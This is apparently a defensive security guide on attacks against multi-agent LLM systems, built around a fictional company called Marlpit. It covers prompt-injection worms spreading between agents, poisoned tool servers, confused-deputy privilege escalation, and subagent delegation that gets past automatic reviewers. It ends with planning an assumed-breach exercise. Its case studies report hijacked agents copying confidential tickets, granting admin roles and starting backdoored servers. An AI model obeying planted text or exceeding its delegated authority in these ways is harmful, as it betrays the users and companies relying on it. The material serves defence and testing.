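Discussion helped when the tampering was easy to notice, such as an answer outside the range of a multiple-choice question. It helped much less when the tampering added code that left the rest of the program working. The designs also used different numbers of agents, so their shape may not explain all of the difference. The position of the intercepted agent also mattered. In the complete design, the attacker's success rate on the biology questions rose from 43.9% to 95.3% when the attacker intercepted the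 last agent to speak instead of the second.

He and colleagues then tested two published systems in which agents play the staff of a software company. Against MetaGPT, whose agents work in a chain, the attack succeeded in at least 75% of cases whichever agent they targeted. Against ChatDev, it never succeeded through the agents playing the chief executive and chief product officer, but it succeeded in 45% to 69% of cases through the chief technology officer and programmer. He and colleagues attribute ChatDev's resistance to the fixed goal and output it sets for each phase. That explanation is plausible, because the two executives' lack of a coding role doesn't seem to be enough to explain the failures. MetaGPT's product manager doesn't write code either, yet attacks through it succeeded at least 90% of the time.

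Marlpit's ticket and finance agents form a short chain in which no other agent checks the request. But the warehouse login can't intercept their messages, so the experiment's starting condition doesn't hold. It would if an untrusted relay carried the messages. Ordinary transport encryption protects messages on the way to and from a relay, but not inside a relay that decrypts them. *MIRROR* (2026) notes that end-to-end digital signatures would solve this, but would require storing and replacing private keys inside agent software that is prone to leaking data. Signatures would not stop Marlpit's attacker, though, because the ticket agent itself wrote the false message.

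### Spread between agents in 2026

Morris II ran on a purpose-built assistant. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead used unmodified OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and connect to chat services. The agents ran on an isolated network with simulated chat channels.

An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved the planted instructions in its own configuration, acted on them after a restart, and passed them on to another agent. This happened in 63% of 2,250 trials. The rate ranged from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5, and the tests did not include models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Each trial allowed up to three attempts. The route also made a difference:

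| Route | Success | Average hops, out of five | Success per hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party add-on | 82% | 4.8 | 96% |
| Direct message | 55% | 3.0 | 74% |
| Web page | 51% | 4.1 | 86% |

Add-ons and web pages stayed the same at every hop, but each agent's model rewrote direct messages, and the instructions became vaguer. At a constant 74% per hop, a direct message would get through three hops about 41% of the time (0.74³), compared with 88% for an add-on.

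Rewriting may not protect agents for long. Zha and Wang developed a method for producing text that still works after it is summarized or paraphrased, and they report that it spread over three hops between different open-source agent frameworks. They ran the tests in controlled environments and are withholding the names of the frameworks while the developers work on fixes. They describe compliance rates only as "high" or "lower", so their results can't be compared with AgentWorm's.

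A defence test in *AgentWorm* shows that a team measuring only overall success can miss an attack that is still spreading. Blocking the agents' command-line tool reduced the overall success rate to zero, because the planted commands could no longer run, but 75% of agents still saved the instructions and 70% still passed them on. A sandbox that discarded all file changes stopped the spread. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configuration files that Zhang and colleagues could read had this sandbox turned on, although people who publish their settings may not be typical.

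AgentWorm persisted by getting an agent to rewrite its own configuration. Marlpit's ticket agent can't do that, so an attacker would have to rely on the wiki page for persistence.

### Compromised tool servers

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) divides it into three parts. The host is the application that a person uses, the client is the component inside it that manages connections, and the server is an outside program that offers tools, data or prompts. The model uses the server's description of a tool to decide when to call it, so whoever runs the server can put text into the model's context before the agent calls any tool.

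A company may approve a harmless server that later becomes hostile. *MCP-38* (2026) describes an attacker who takes over an account belonging to a calculator tool's maintainer, then adds instructions to the tool's description for stealing cloud credentials. An attacker could also buy a server's expired web domain. Some hosts restart every registered server without asking again, according to *MCP-DPT* (2026), so the user may never see the change. *MCP-38* recommends storing a hash, a short fingerprint, of each approved description and asking for new approval when the description changes. This would catch an altered description but not false data in a tool's results.

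A hostile server can affect the company's other servers without contacting them. Its text enters the context they all share, and the model may then call another server's tool with that tool's permissions. Maloyan and Namiot measured this in a laboratory with one compromised server among several. Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time with one server connected and 78.3% with five. With five, 72.4% of attacks also affected the operations of other servers.

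The study used models from 2024, so current attack success rates may well be lower. It also attributes much of the danger to MCP itself, because attacks that crossed between servers succeeded in 61.3% of cases, compared with 19.7% when the agent called equivalent tools directly. That gap is hard to interpret, since results from direct calls usually share a context too.

Better evidence exists about how deployed servers are set up. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, scanned the public internet in July 2026, confirmed 640 MCP servers in production use and tested 414 of them. He found 68 reportable vulnerabilities, and 91.8% of the tested servers did not use OAuth, a standard way of granting programs limited access. Some of the servers without OAuth may offer only public information and need no login. The scan provides little evidence about servers inside company networks, and a vulnerable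 server has not necessarily been compromised.

If Marlpit connected the ticket agent to an outside address-checking server, the graph would gain an arrow from that server to the ticket agent. Whoever controlled the server could then reach the approval queue without a warehouse login.

### Which links the controls cut

Separated contexts keep text from one source out of the session that uses another. Maloyan and Namiot compared three levels of separation between tool servers:

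| Separation | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| User approves each transfer | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| No transfers | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Full separation prevented most attacks but also blocked about a third of the work, because many tasks involve taking data from one tool to another. When the model was told not to pass data between servers without permission, attacks still succeeded 47.2% of the time.

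Separation also has to cover the output returned to the main conversation. Brodt and colleagues describe attacks on agents that fix their plan before reading untrusted text. The text causes the agent to leave a conditional instruction in the main conversation, which takes effect when the user later says something ordinary, such as "thanks". At Marlpit, a separate session that read each ticket and returned a free-text summary could pass on an attacker's request in the same way.

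Typed messages address this by replacing free text with fixed fields. The ticket agent might send only a customer number, an invoice number and a reason chosen from a list. Ordinary code would check that the invoice exists and take the payee from the supplier register, so the attacker could not pass an invented payee to the next agent. ChatDev's results give this idea some indirect support, and Zha and Wang use a similar rule to keep free-form summaries out of an agent's trusted memory. The attacker could still name a real invoice that Marlpit should not pay yet, and adding a free-text "comments" field would undo most of the benefit.

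Restricted destinations limit whom an agent can contact. Zenity's replica only needed to email the employees in its own list, so a rule allowing only those recipients would have kept its answers from the attacker. Marlpit could remove the finance agent from the ticket agent's list of recipients, which would make the approval queue unreachable, but staff would then have to pass on refund requests themselves. Such a rule can't stop a worm like Morris II from spreading through recipients that users have chosen.

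Short-lived credentials make it harder for an attacker to move between systems using stored credentials. If an access key expires after ten minutes, a copy in an old log or memory is useless to someone who finds it the next day. An attacker can still use the key before it expires. Short-lived credentials also don't block the path from the wiki to the approval queue, because both agents on that path use valid credentials throughout.

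Marlpit can make all these changes to its own three agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls this control "singular governance" and points out that a company loses some of it when its agents deal with other organisations' systems. Marlpit could disconnect an outside tool server or check what it returns, but could not make the server's owner protect the maintainer's account.

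Typed messages look like the best first change for the finance agent, because they let refund requests through but stop the ticket agent from introducing a new payee. The team can test them without first having to trick a model, by sending the finance agent a message with an invented supplier and checking that the code rejects it.

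## Gaining privileges through an agent's permissions

Typed messages would stop Marlpit's ticket agent from inventing a payee, but the agent could still edit every customer record, no matter who opened the ticket. An attacker who can influence an agent can use its permissions. How far those permissions extend depends on which account the agent runs under, what one agent passes to the next, and whether software outside the model checks each action.

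### Permission escalation and instruction escalation

Permission escalation concerns what the attacker's own account allows, and instruction escalation concerns whose text the model obeys. An attack can involve one without the other:

| What happens at Marlpit | Instruction escalation | Permission escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text on a wiki page makes the document assistant answer in rhyme | Yes | No |
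| A warehouse ticket openly asks for a change to a customer's record, and the ticket agent makes it | No | Yes |
| Hidden text on a wiki page makes the ticket agent change a record while it handles a colleague's ticket | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, the fault lies in the account the agent uses. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an employee outside the privileged IT group asks a patching agent to install an update and clear the firewall logs. The agent does both because its write access covers both.

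How an attacker gains privileges through an agent depends mostly on the account the agent uses. If the agent has a powerful service account and takes requests from anyone, the attacker may only need to ask it to act. If the agent has only the rights of the employee it is working for, the attacker has to get it to follow their text while it works on that employee's task. EchoLeak worked the second way, with Copilot using an email recipient's access on the sender's behalf.

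Siu and colleagues also separate two properties in their framework. Source authorization requires instructions to come from an authenticated source, and data isolation requires information to flow only where permissions allow. A ticket from a logged-in warehouse employee would probably satisfy source authorization but could still violate data isolation.

### The confused deputy at Marlpit

The permission graph from the same framework allows an exact definition. Let **R** be the set of permissions, so that (*x*, *r*) ∈ **R** means that *x* may use resource *r*. An agent *a* acts as a confused deputy for a user *u* when

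(*u*, *r*) ∉ **R**, (*a*, *r*) ∈ **R**, and *a* uses *r* on behalf of *u*

Software can check the first two conditions against the company's access lists. The third is harder to check because it depends on whose text the model acted on. Siu and colleagues include a function that identifies this text, but they present it as an ideal, since a real program would have to infer the answer from the workings of a neural network.

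Take two people who open tickets at Marlpit, the warehouse employee and an account manager who looks after customers:

| Right | Warehouse employee | Account manager | Ticket agent's service account | Shared by employee and agent | Shared by manager and agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket and the wiki | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edit the wiki | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Edit customer records | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
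| Message the finance agent | No | No | Yes | No | No |

At present the agent has every right in the service account's column, whoever opened the ticket. The warehouse employee can therefore change a customer's record by asking. Marlpit could instead let the agent use only the rights that it and the requester both hold:

*P*(effective) = *P*(*u*) ∩ *P*(*a*)

Her ticket could then no longer change a record, even if the model agreed to try.

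The intersection would cause two problems that Marlpit would notice quickly. No employee has the right to message the finance agent, so refund requests would stop until the company gave account managers that right. The agent also couldn't do things for people that they can't do themselves, which is largely why a help desk exists. If a warehouse employee spotted a wrong delivery address in a customer's record, the agent could only prepare the correction and leave an account manager to make it. That is slower, but the delay seems acceptable for that kind of change.

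### When the requester already has the right

Suppose the account manager opens a ticket about a returned pump. The agent's search retrieves the wiki page that the attacker edited, and the text on that page leads the agent to change another customer's record. The intersection of permissions allows the change because both the manager and the agent may edit that record. The agent is acting as a confused deputy for the attacker rather than the manager, but the check doesn't cover the attacker's permissions.

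Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni tested Now Assist, the AI platform of ServiceNow, which sells software for handling tickets and other office work. He created a user who could open tickets but not read other people's, and put an instruction in the description of that user's ticket. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, the agent needed an ability it lacked, so the platform found a second agent that could read and update records. The second agent copied the text of a confidential ticket into the low-privileged user's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

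By default, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of the person who started the interaction, so both agents had the administrator's rights. AppOmni describes a weaker agent handing work to a more powerful one, which could mislead readers because the second agent had more powerful tools but the same rights. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator's role, which raises that user's own permissions.

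Three default settings made the recruitment possible: the language model supported the discovery of other agents, the agents were on the same team, and each was visible to the others. ServiceNow told AppOmni that it intended this behaviour, and it clarified its documentation. In November 2025, The Hacker News (2025) quoted Costello as saying that the cause was configuration and not a bug in the AI. AppOmni gives no success rate and sells a product that monitors for such behaviour, but ServiceNow's confirmation makes the mechanism credible.

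AppOmni found another ServiceNow flaw that is easy to confuse with this one. CX Today's *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents* reports that attackers could impersonate an administrator and run a built-in agent to create a new account with the administrator's role. This attack doesn't require hiding text in a ticket, and the remedy is better authentication.

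One way to deal with planted text is to count its authors as well. David C's rule, under which a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose text it is processing, extends the intersection to

*P*(effective) = *P*(*a*) ∩ *P*(*u*) ∩ *P*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *P*(*x*ₙ)

where *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the authors of everything else in the context. In Costello's test, the ticket's author could not read the confidential ticket, so the agents could not have read it either. At Marlpit, though, anyone can edit the wiki. A single page that a warehouse employee had once corrected would stop the agent from editing records for the account manager. The rule becomes practical if the agent searches only procedures whose few named editors may also edit customer records.

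### Text that gains authority as it moves

The extended rule needs software that remembers who wrote each piece of text. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, found that popular coding agents lose track of this in ordinary use. Their study concerns the harness, the software around a model that assembles its context and runs its tools. A harness gives each piece of text a level, and models learn to trust some levels more than others:

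tool output < user message < system instructions

When a main agent delegates a job to a subagent, the harness starts a new context and puts the job there as a user message. If the main agent took the job from a file, text that entered as tool output has now become a user's request. For a piece of text *c*, instruction escalation has occurred when

*L*ₖ(*c*) > *L*₀(*c*)

where *L*₀ is the level at which the text first entered and *L*ₖ is its level after the harness has rebuilt the context *k* times.

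Here the model correctly reads the label for the text's source, but the label is wrong. Training a model to follow labels more strictly would not help and might make things worse. In the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured, by contrast, the model misidentifies where text came from.

In one comparison, GPT-5.5 read a request in a project file to start a server with an obvious backdoor, inspected the server, and refused. When the main agent passed the same request to a subagent running the same model, the subagent started the server. He and colleagues repeated the test with an automatic reviewer, a second model that approves or blocks risky actions. The reviewer rated the action as high risk but allowed it because the record appeared to show that the user had approved it.

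The full study covered 13 harmful goals, such as stealing credentials, deleting a database and installing remote access, with up to ten attempts at each. The attacker controlled only the files in a software project. These are the results when the agents could act without any review:

| Harness and model | Goals reached by ordinary injection | Goals reached through delegation | Success per attempt through delegation | Goals reached with the harm stated in a subagent's system instructions |
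|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 | 13 | 31.7% | 0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 | 13 | 100% | 7 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 | 13 | 61.7% | 8 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 | 13 | 61.7% | 11 |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 | 13 | 64.9% | 7 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 | 13 | 72.5% | 13 |

Automatic review blocked every ordinary injection on the three harnesses that offer it, but the attack through delegation still reached all 13 goals on all three. Claude Code refused every time when a subagent's system instructions openly included the harmful change. When those instructions only pointed to a separate script that contained the harm, the attack reached every goal on every harness and succeeded in 86.7% of attempts against Claude Code.

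A goal counted as reached if one attempt in ten succeeded, so reaching 13 goals out of 13 doesn't mean the attack works reliably. The researchers also wrote subtler text for Claude Code than for the others. A coding agent runs commands on a developer's machine, which Marlpit's agents can't do. The comparison with ordinary injection is still strong evidence that the label made the difference, because the harmful scripts were in plain view in both cases.

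The reviewer's mistake also shows how one kind of escalation can lead to the other. Codex can run in a sandbox without network access and ask the reviewer for permission to go outside it. The reviewer granted a permission because of text that had gained the authority of an instruction.

Saved goals and scheduled tasks offer another route besides delegation. Some harnesses let an agent save a long-running goal or schedule a task, and later return the saved text to the model as a user message. He and colleagues tested four such features and reached all 13 test goals with each. In Claude Code, the working agent received the scheduled text as a user's request, but the reviewer did not see it.

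If Marlpit's software presents the ticket agent's message to the finance agent's model as a user message, text from the wiki can arrive with an employee's authority. The team can check how the message is presented by reading a log of what the model received, without attacking anything.

### How delegated authority grows

Text is half of what passes between agents. The other half is the credential that lets the next agent act. A delegated credential is a digital token that lets a program act for someone else within a stated scope, such as reading files. When an agent hands part of a job to another, the scope should stay the same or shrink:

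*s*₀ ⊇ *s*₁ ⊇ … ⊇ *s*ₙ

Here *s*₀ is what the person allowed and *s*ₙ is what the last agent in the chain may do. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, show how the chain breaks with an invented case about invoices:

1. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The agent reads a message that contains an outsider's text.
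3. The text asks for something else, such as a payment.
4. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without saying that the job was limited to reading.
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
6. The payment service knows which agent called it but can't tell that an outsider's text led to the call.

The scope is lost at the fourth step because the finance agent has its own credential for payments, so *s*₁ contains a right that was not in *s*₀. No password has been stolen, and every login check passes.

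Ordinary tokens make this loss likely. A scope that permits sending email usually records neither the task nor the approved recipients. Agents also summarize a job when they describe it to each other, and can easily leave out a limit such as "only read". A token can also remain valid after the job has ended. Surapani and colleagues point out that a call may be proper as the first step of a job but improper as the fiftieth.

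Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, start from the assumption that an attacker controls everything the model writes. Their test is whether the agent can then exceed the authority that someone delegated to it. They derive eight requirements:

- Each agent's authority traces back to a grant from a person.
- Authority can only narrow at each handover.
- A token works only for the program that received it.
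- Tokens expire soon.
- Keys change automatically.
- The company can withdraw authority quickly.
- A tamper-evident log records every privileged action.
- Software outside the model makes the access decisions.

Dantuluri and Sundi consider the last the most important, since a model that controls access will grant it if hijacked. Three common frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, met none of the eight by default. The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 authorization rules met some of them but did not narrow authority from one agent to the next. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted stand-in for the model, but assessed CrewAI and AutoGen by inspecting their code and the protocol by reading its specification.

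They then built a broker, a program that issues a narrower token at each handover and checks it at each tool call. It rejected 200,000 forged or altered tokens. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised subagent could carry out 1.5 actions on average, compared with 8,100 when agents passed one broad token along. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, a negligible addition to the time a model needs to answer.

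The figure of 1.5 is just the size of the jobs in the simulation. The useful result is that the damage stays the same as the company adds tools. The tests used no live model, the code is not public, and both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. Dantuluri and Sundi confirmed that a stolen token works if the attacker can also pass as the program it belongs to.

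Their claim to block the confused deputy also needs qualifying. The broker stops an agent from exceeding its grant, but Marlpit's finance agent is allowed to propose payments, so a false payment proposal stays within its grant unless the token also names the payee.

### Checking each action

Common frameworks leave it to the company to check the payee. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) distinguishes a capability gate, which controls which tools an agent can see, from per-call authorization, which controls whether the agent may call a tool with particular values. He examined the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the agent toolkit from Stripe, a payment company. All three had capability gates, but by default none checked the values in a call against a policy before running it.

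Such frameworks do check the form of a call. They can reject an account number of the wrong type, but a correctly typed number for the attacker's account passes. To demonstrate this, Mellafe Zuvic sent a fixed request to change a payout account through LangChain's normal path, with an imitation of a merchant's system behind it. The change went through. His own control, ScopeGate, refused the identical request. It allows a call only if

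- the company's policy covers the tool,
- restricted values, such as the destination account, are on an approved list,
- any amount is a real number below a ceiling,
- and the call carries a trusted key, where the policy requires one, to limit repeats.

ScopeGate also treats an error as a refusal. It refused all 48 prepared attacks. An attacking model that could read the reasons for each refusal made 29 unauthorised attempts in 40 rounds, and ScopeGate refused those too. An earlier version let through an amount that was "not a number", a special value in computer arithmetic, because a simple check for whether an amount exceeds the ceiling does not catch it.

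ScopeGate refused none of ten legitimate calls, but this is thin evidence that it preserves usefulness, because a control that wrongly refused 26% of legitimate calls would still allow all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). One person designed the control, the attacks and the tests, so an outside team might well find a way past it.

Mellafe Zuvic also compared how often models attempt unauthorised calls when the planted text presents the call as part of the task. The average was 60.3% for 12 cheaper models and 18.9% for 15 leading ones. The attempts took place in a sandbox, with no money at stake. But a company is likely to choose a cheaper model for work like sorting tickets, and results for the leading models would then overstate how well its system resists these attacks.

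The approved list must come from somewhere the model can't influence, even indirectly. Marlpit could easily break this condition by keeping bank details in customer records and checking each refund against them. The ticket agent could then change the details before requesting the refund, and the check would still find a match. Marlpit should remove the ticket agent's access to bank details before relying on the check.

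Where the check sits also matters. Surapani and colleagues observe that a control close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass, while one at the payment service is hard to bypass but may have only the calling agent's identity. They recommend several layers of controls. Even so, checking each call separately can miss a harmful combination. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send an email, but it can leak the file by doing one after the other.

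### Rules that follow the information

Mandatory access control deals with such combinations by applying rules to the path information takes. Administrators set the rules, and neither users nor programs can override them. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for agents called SEAgent. Administrators label each agent, tool and database, for example by how sensitive it is. SEAgent tracks how information flows, including between agents and over several rounds of conversation, and then allows an action, blocks it or asks the user.

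Their definition of privilege escalation suits cases like ServiceNow's. If *T*_q is the smallest set of actions needed for the user's request *q*, then any action *τ* outside it is an escalation:

*τ* ∉ *T*_q

Categorising a ticket, as the administrator wanted, did not require copying a confidential one, so the copying counts as privilege escalation even though the administrator had the right to do it. Read literally, the definition misses the warehouse employee who openly asks for a change to a record, because her request needs that change. But Ji and colleagues count malicious users among their attackers, so they probably mean only requests that a user is entitled to make. Software cannot know *T*_q in advance, so SEAgent works from labels and paths instead.

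In one of their demonstrations, the owner of a smart home asks an assistant to read messages from a guest, and text from the guest tells it to open the front door. The owner is allowed to open the door, so the guest is again using an authorised person's permissions. The attack remained practical against SecAlign, a defence that trains the model to resist injected commands. A rule that text from a guest may not trigger the door tool would stop the attack, however the guest phrased the message. Marlpit's equivalent would be a rule that text from a page open to all staff may not trigger an edit to a customer record unless someone approves the edit.

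No attack succeeded against SEAgent on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two public sets of attacks on agents that use tools. SEAgent completed about as many tasks as an agent with no protection. IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that keeps tools apart, reduced task success by up to 34% and wrongly flagged up to 20% of harmless cases when a task needed several tools. In tests with several agents, SEAgent raised the share of achieved goals by up to 10.7%, perhaps because it also selects which parts of a conversation to keep in the context.

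A rate of zero on known test sets is encouraging but not a guarantee. The result depends on correct labels, and a company with hundreds of tools would have to keep those labels correct as the tools change. Ji and colleagues also assume that the tools are trustworthy, which excludes the compromised tool servers described earlier. Because SEAgent can respond by asking the user, its safety may depend partly on the user's answer.

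### Human approval

AppOmni likewise recommends a supervised mode in which a person approves each powerful action. It warns that a ServiceNow setting, off by default, makes all of an agent's tools run unsupervised if any one of them does. A company that thinks it requires human approval should check for settings like this.

Approval works only if people read what they approve. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many requests lead people to click mechanically and grant broad "remember my approval" permissions, and that only asking whether to allow an action gives them little information for deciding. They would have each request show the action and its values, the kind of data involved and the sources that influenced the action, and let the person narrow the request. They would also reserve approval for actions such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, and log low-risk reads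 without asking for approval.

The sources of a proposal matter most to Marlpit's approver. "Pay £4,000 to a new supplier" looks routine until a note shows that the proposal began with a warehouse ticket and a wiki page someone edited yesterday, which is odd. The approver can see those sources only if the software kept the history that coding harnesses tend to lose.

The measured results for these defences come from different tests, so they don't rank the methods:

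| Defence | Measured security | Measured loss of usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory access control (Ji and colleagues) | ASR of 0% on two test sets | Little or none |
| Check of each call (Mellafe Zuvic) | Refused all 77 unauthorised attempts | None of ten legitimate calls refused |
| Narrowing tokens (Dantuluri and Sundi) | 1.5 reachable actions instead of 8,100 | 2.6 microseconds per check, with no real tasks tested |
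| Review by a second model (He and colleagues) | Stopped ordinary injection, but all 13 goals remained reachable through delegation | Not measured |

The table has no row for human approval because none of these studies measured how often people approve a well-disguised malicious request. In Maloyan and Namiot's test of tool servers, almost a third of attacks still succeeded when the user had to approve each transfer. A good approval screen might stop more of them.

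### The Five Eyes guidance

Governments have begun to advise companies on how much authority to give agents. The guidance with the patching example comes from six security agencies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May 2026. The agencies tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

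Two of its invented scenarios resemble Marlpit. In one, a company gives a procurement agent wide access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews the agent's permissions only at launch. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action, so detection takes longer.

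In another example, an agent that sorts customer support tickets keeps using permission decisions made at startup. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners call these stale "allow" decisions. An attacker who has compromised an added scheduling component uses the stale decisions to reach functions that should need a fresh check, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The remedy is to check permission at every call, as ScopeGate does.

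The guidance reports no experiments, so its scenarios illustrate risks without showing how common they are. Many companies already use agents in ways that its advice on low-risk tasks would rule out. Marlpit's ticket agent edits customer records, which is hard to call low-risk, and its finance agent is close to low-risk only because it can't release money. To follow the advice, Marlpit would let the ticket agent draft changes to records and have an account manager make them. The agent would still save most of the typing, and its service account would no longer need permission to edit records.

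## Running an assumed-breach exercise

Before Marlpit cuts the ticket agent's permissions, it can test what an attacker could do with the current ones and whether anyone would notice. Financial regulators publish detailed procedures for this kind of exercise because they require some banks and insurers to let testers attack their live systems. As a pump distributor, Marlpit isn't bound by those rules, but most of them would make sense for it too.

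### Duties of the three teams

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets rules for what it calls threat-led penetration testing. Within the company, it divides the work between a red team that attacks, a blue team that defends, and the control team. At Marlpit, the duties would look like this:

| Team | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking | Writes the test plan and the planted text | Follows the plan, logs every action and reports at least weekly | Removes what it planted and reports what worked and what failed |
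| Defending | Does its normal work, unaware of the exercise | Investigates and responds to whatever it notices | Matches its alerts and logs to the steps of the attack |
| Control | Sets limits, obtains permissions and approves the plan | Gives agreed help, keeps false alarms from spreading and can stop the test | Tells the defenders, checks the clean-up and leads the joint review |

The control team should be as small as possible, since defenders who know about a test are likely to be more alert. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the guide to a scheme that British regulators have used since 2014, recommends choosing senior people at the top of the incident-reporting chain for the team. If staff escalate an alert, it then reaches someone who knows about the test and can keep the company from shutting down its warehouse in response.

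CBEST usually allows one expert per tested system on the control team. At Marlpit, the administrator who set up the ticket agent could be the only person who can read its logs, so putting that administrator on the control team would remove the defender most likely to notice the attack. Marlpit could avoid this by teaching a second person to read the logs before the exercise.

### Objective and starting access

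An objective should be an event that the team can observe, such as the finance agent proposing a payment to the test account, rather than a general task like "test the ticket agent". The EU regulation calls such a target a flag and requires the company to state which aspect of security it concerns. A false payment proposal concerns integrity, so the team would learn little from it about whether an attacker could steal contracts. Marlpit could add a second flag for confidentiality, such as getting a fake contract to a server that the team controls.

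The starting access determines which parts of the attack the exercise can test:

| Starting position | Example at Marlpit | What it can test | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee account | The warehouse login | The whole route from ordinary access to the goal, and whether defenders notice unusual use | How an attacker would get the login |
| Write access to one document collection | The wiki's procedures section | Whether a search returns the planted text and what the agents do with it | Discovery through the assistant, and attacks through tickets or mail |
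| Compromised tool | An address-checking server that returns text chosen by the team | Whether one tool's output can cause misuse of another | Retrieval from the wiki, and how an attacker would take over the tool |
| Low-privilege agent | A stand-in agent that can only message the ticket agent | Whether other agents trust its requests and whether its authority stays narrow | Whether planted text could have taken over the first agent |

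An employee account gives the most realistic exercise, because the attacker can question the assistant, edit the wiki and choose the wording of a ticket. With write access alone, the team would have to wait for a genuine ticket on the right subject or ask the control team to open one. But with an employee account, one failed step can block everything after it. For example, if the ticket agent ignores the planted page, the team learns nothing about the finance agent.

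The team can avoid this problem by running a stand-in agent from a script that sends chosen messages, so a refusal by its own model can't spoil the test. Marlpit could begin with the warehouse login and use the stand-in only to test the link to the finance agent. It would have to report the two runs separately, since success with the stand-in doesn't show that a warehouse employee could get that far.

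A compromised tool is a better starting point for a company that relies on outside servers. That attack produces no unusual activity from employee logins, so the exercise also tests whether the defenders monitor anything besides logins.

### Scope and authorisation

The scope lists the systems, accounts and documents that the team may touch. For an agent, it also has to include everything the agent can change and every place that may keep a copy of what it reads, such as indexes, agent memory, logs and backups. If the scope covers a ticket agent but leaves out the customer database that the agent can change, a successful attack will take the team out of scope.

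Under the EU regulation, the company's management body approves the scope, and testers may not add systems to it without authorisation or change information in an uncontrolled way. Editing a wiki page changes information, so Marlpit's authorisation should identify the page, the text and the dates. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a scheme for such tests, also tells companies to get legal advice on activities such as collecting employees' passwords. Marlpit needs similar advice about staff emails that the document assistant might display.

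Marlpit's managers can authorise tests only on what Marlpit controls. The ticket agent may run on one supplier's platform and send its text to another supplier's model, so Marlpit should check both contracts and get written permission that covers the dates, the accounts and the kind of text involved. CBEST advises companies to involve outside suppliers early and, where necessary, to include them in the group that controls the test.

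Another reason to ask the provider is that it might otherwise mistake the exercise for an attack and suspend Marlpit's account, which would also interrupt the staff's genuine work. Anthropic has banned hundreds of accounts for malicious cyber activity. A provider that knows the exact day could watch more closely than usual, but giving it a period of several weeks reduces that problem.

### Preparing documents, records and payments

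Each planted document carries a marker, a unique string that works like a canary token. A label such as "security test" would warn employees and might change how the model treats the page, so the marker should look meaningless. The control team records each marker's location and date. If the defenders report a suspicious page, the control team can tell whether it came from the exercise or from a real intruder.

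The planted text applies only to test tickets, but the model might follow it on genuine tickets too. During the exercise, ordinary code can therefore hold any change the ticket agent makes after reading the marked page, unless the change concerns a fake record. A member of the control team reviews the held changes. This delays some genuine tickets, which is another reason to choose a page on a narrow subject.

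Fake customer records should have the same fields and permissions as real ones, or the test may bypass the checks that protect real customers. They also need a hidden flag that keeps them out of sales reports and mailings. Otherwise, someone might buy inventory to fill a fake customer's large pump order.

The payment system has to block any transfer to the test account, even if the human approver clicks "approve". The control team tests the block with an ordinary proposal before the exercise starts.

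### Recording the model and its configuration

A result applies to one combination of model, instructions, tools and documents. In the competition that He and Zharmagambetov analysed, the most vulnerable model failed 17 times as often as the most resistant one. A supplier could therefore change Marlpit's result greatly by replacing the model, even if Marlpit changed nothing.

The team should record the exact model version, its settings, the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the permissions. It should also record the number of passages each search returns, the embedding model, the active filters and the contents of memory at the start. If the supplier doesn't disclose the model version, the team can at least record the time of each attempt and save the supplier's release notes.

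These records make a later comparison possible. Suppose Marlpit narrows the ticket agent's permissions, the supplier changes the model in the same month, and the attack stops working:

| | Old permissions | New permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | Original result | Shows the effect of the permissions |
| New model | Shows the effect of the model | Shows both effects together |

Marlpit has results only for the old model with the old permissions and the new model with the new permissions, so it can't tell which change helped. If the old model is no longer available, the team can still restore the old permissions in a test copy and try the new model there, provided someone wrote down what those permissions were.

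### Execution and stop conditions

The attacking team follows the order and pace in its plan. The EU regulation requires at least 12 weeks of active testing, during which testers usually have to find their own way in. Marlpit has only five steps and gives testers the login, so it might need less time. But compressing the exercise into two days would make the attacker easier to notice.

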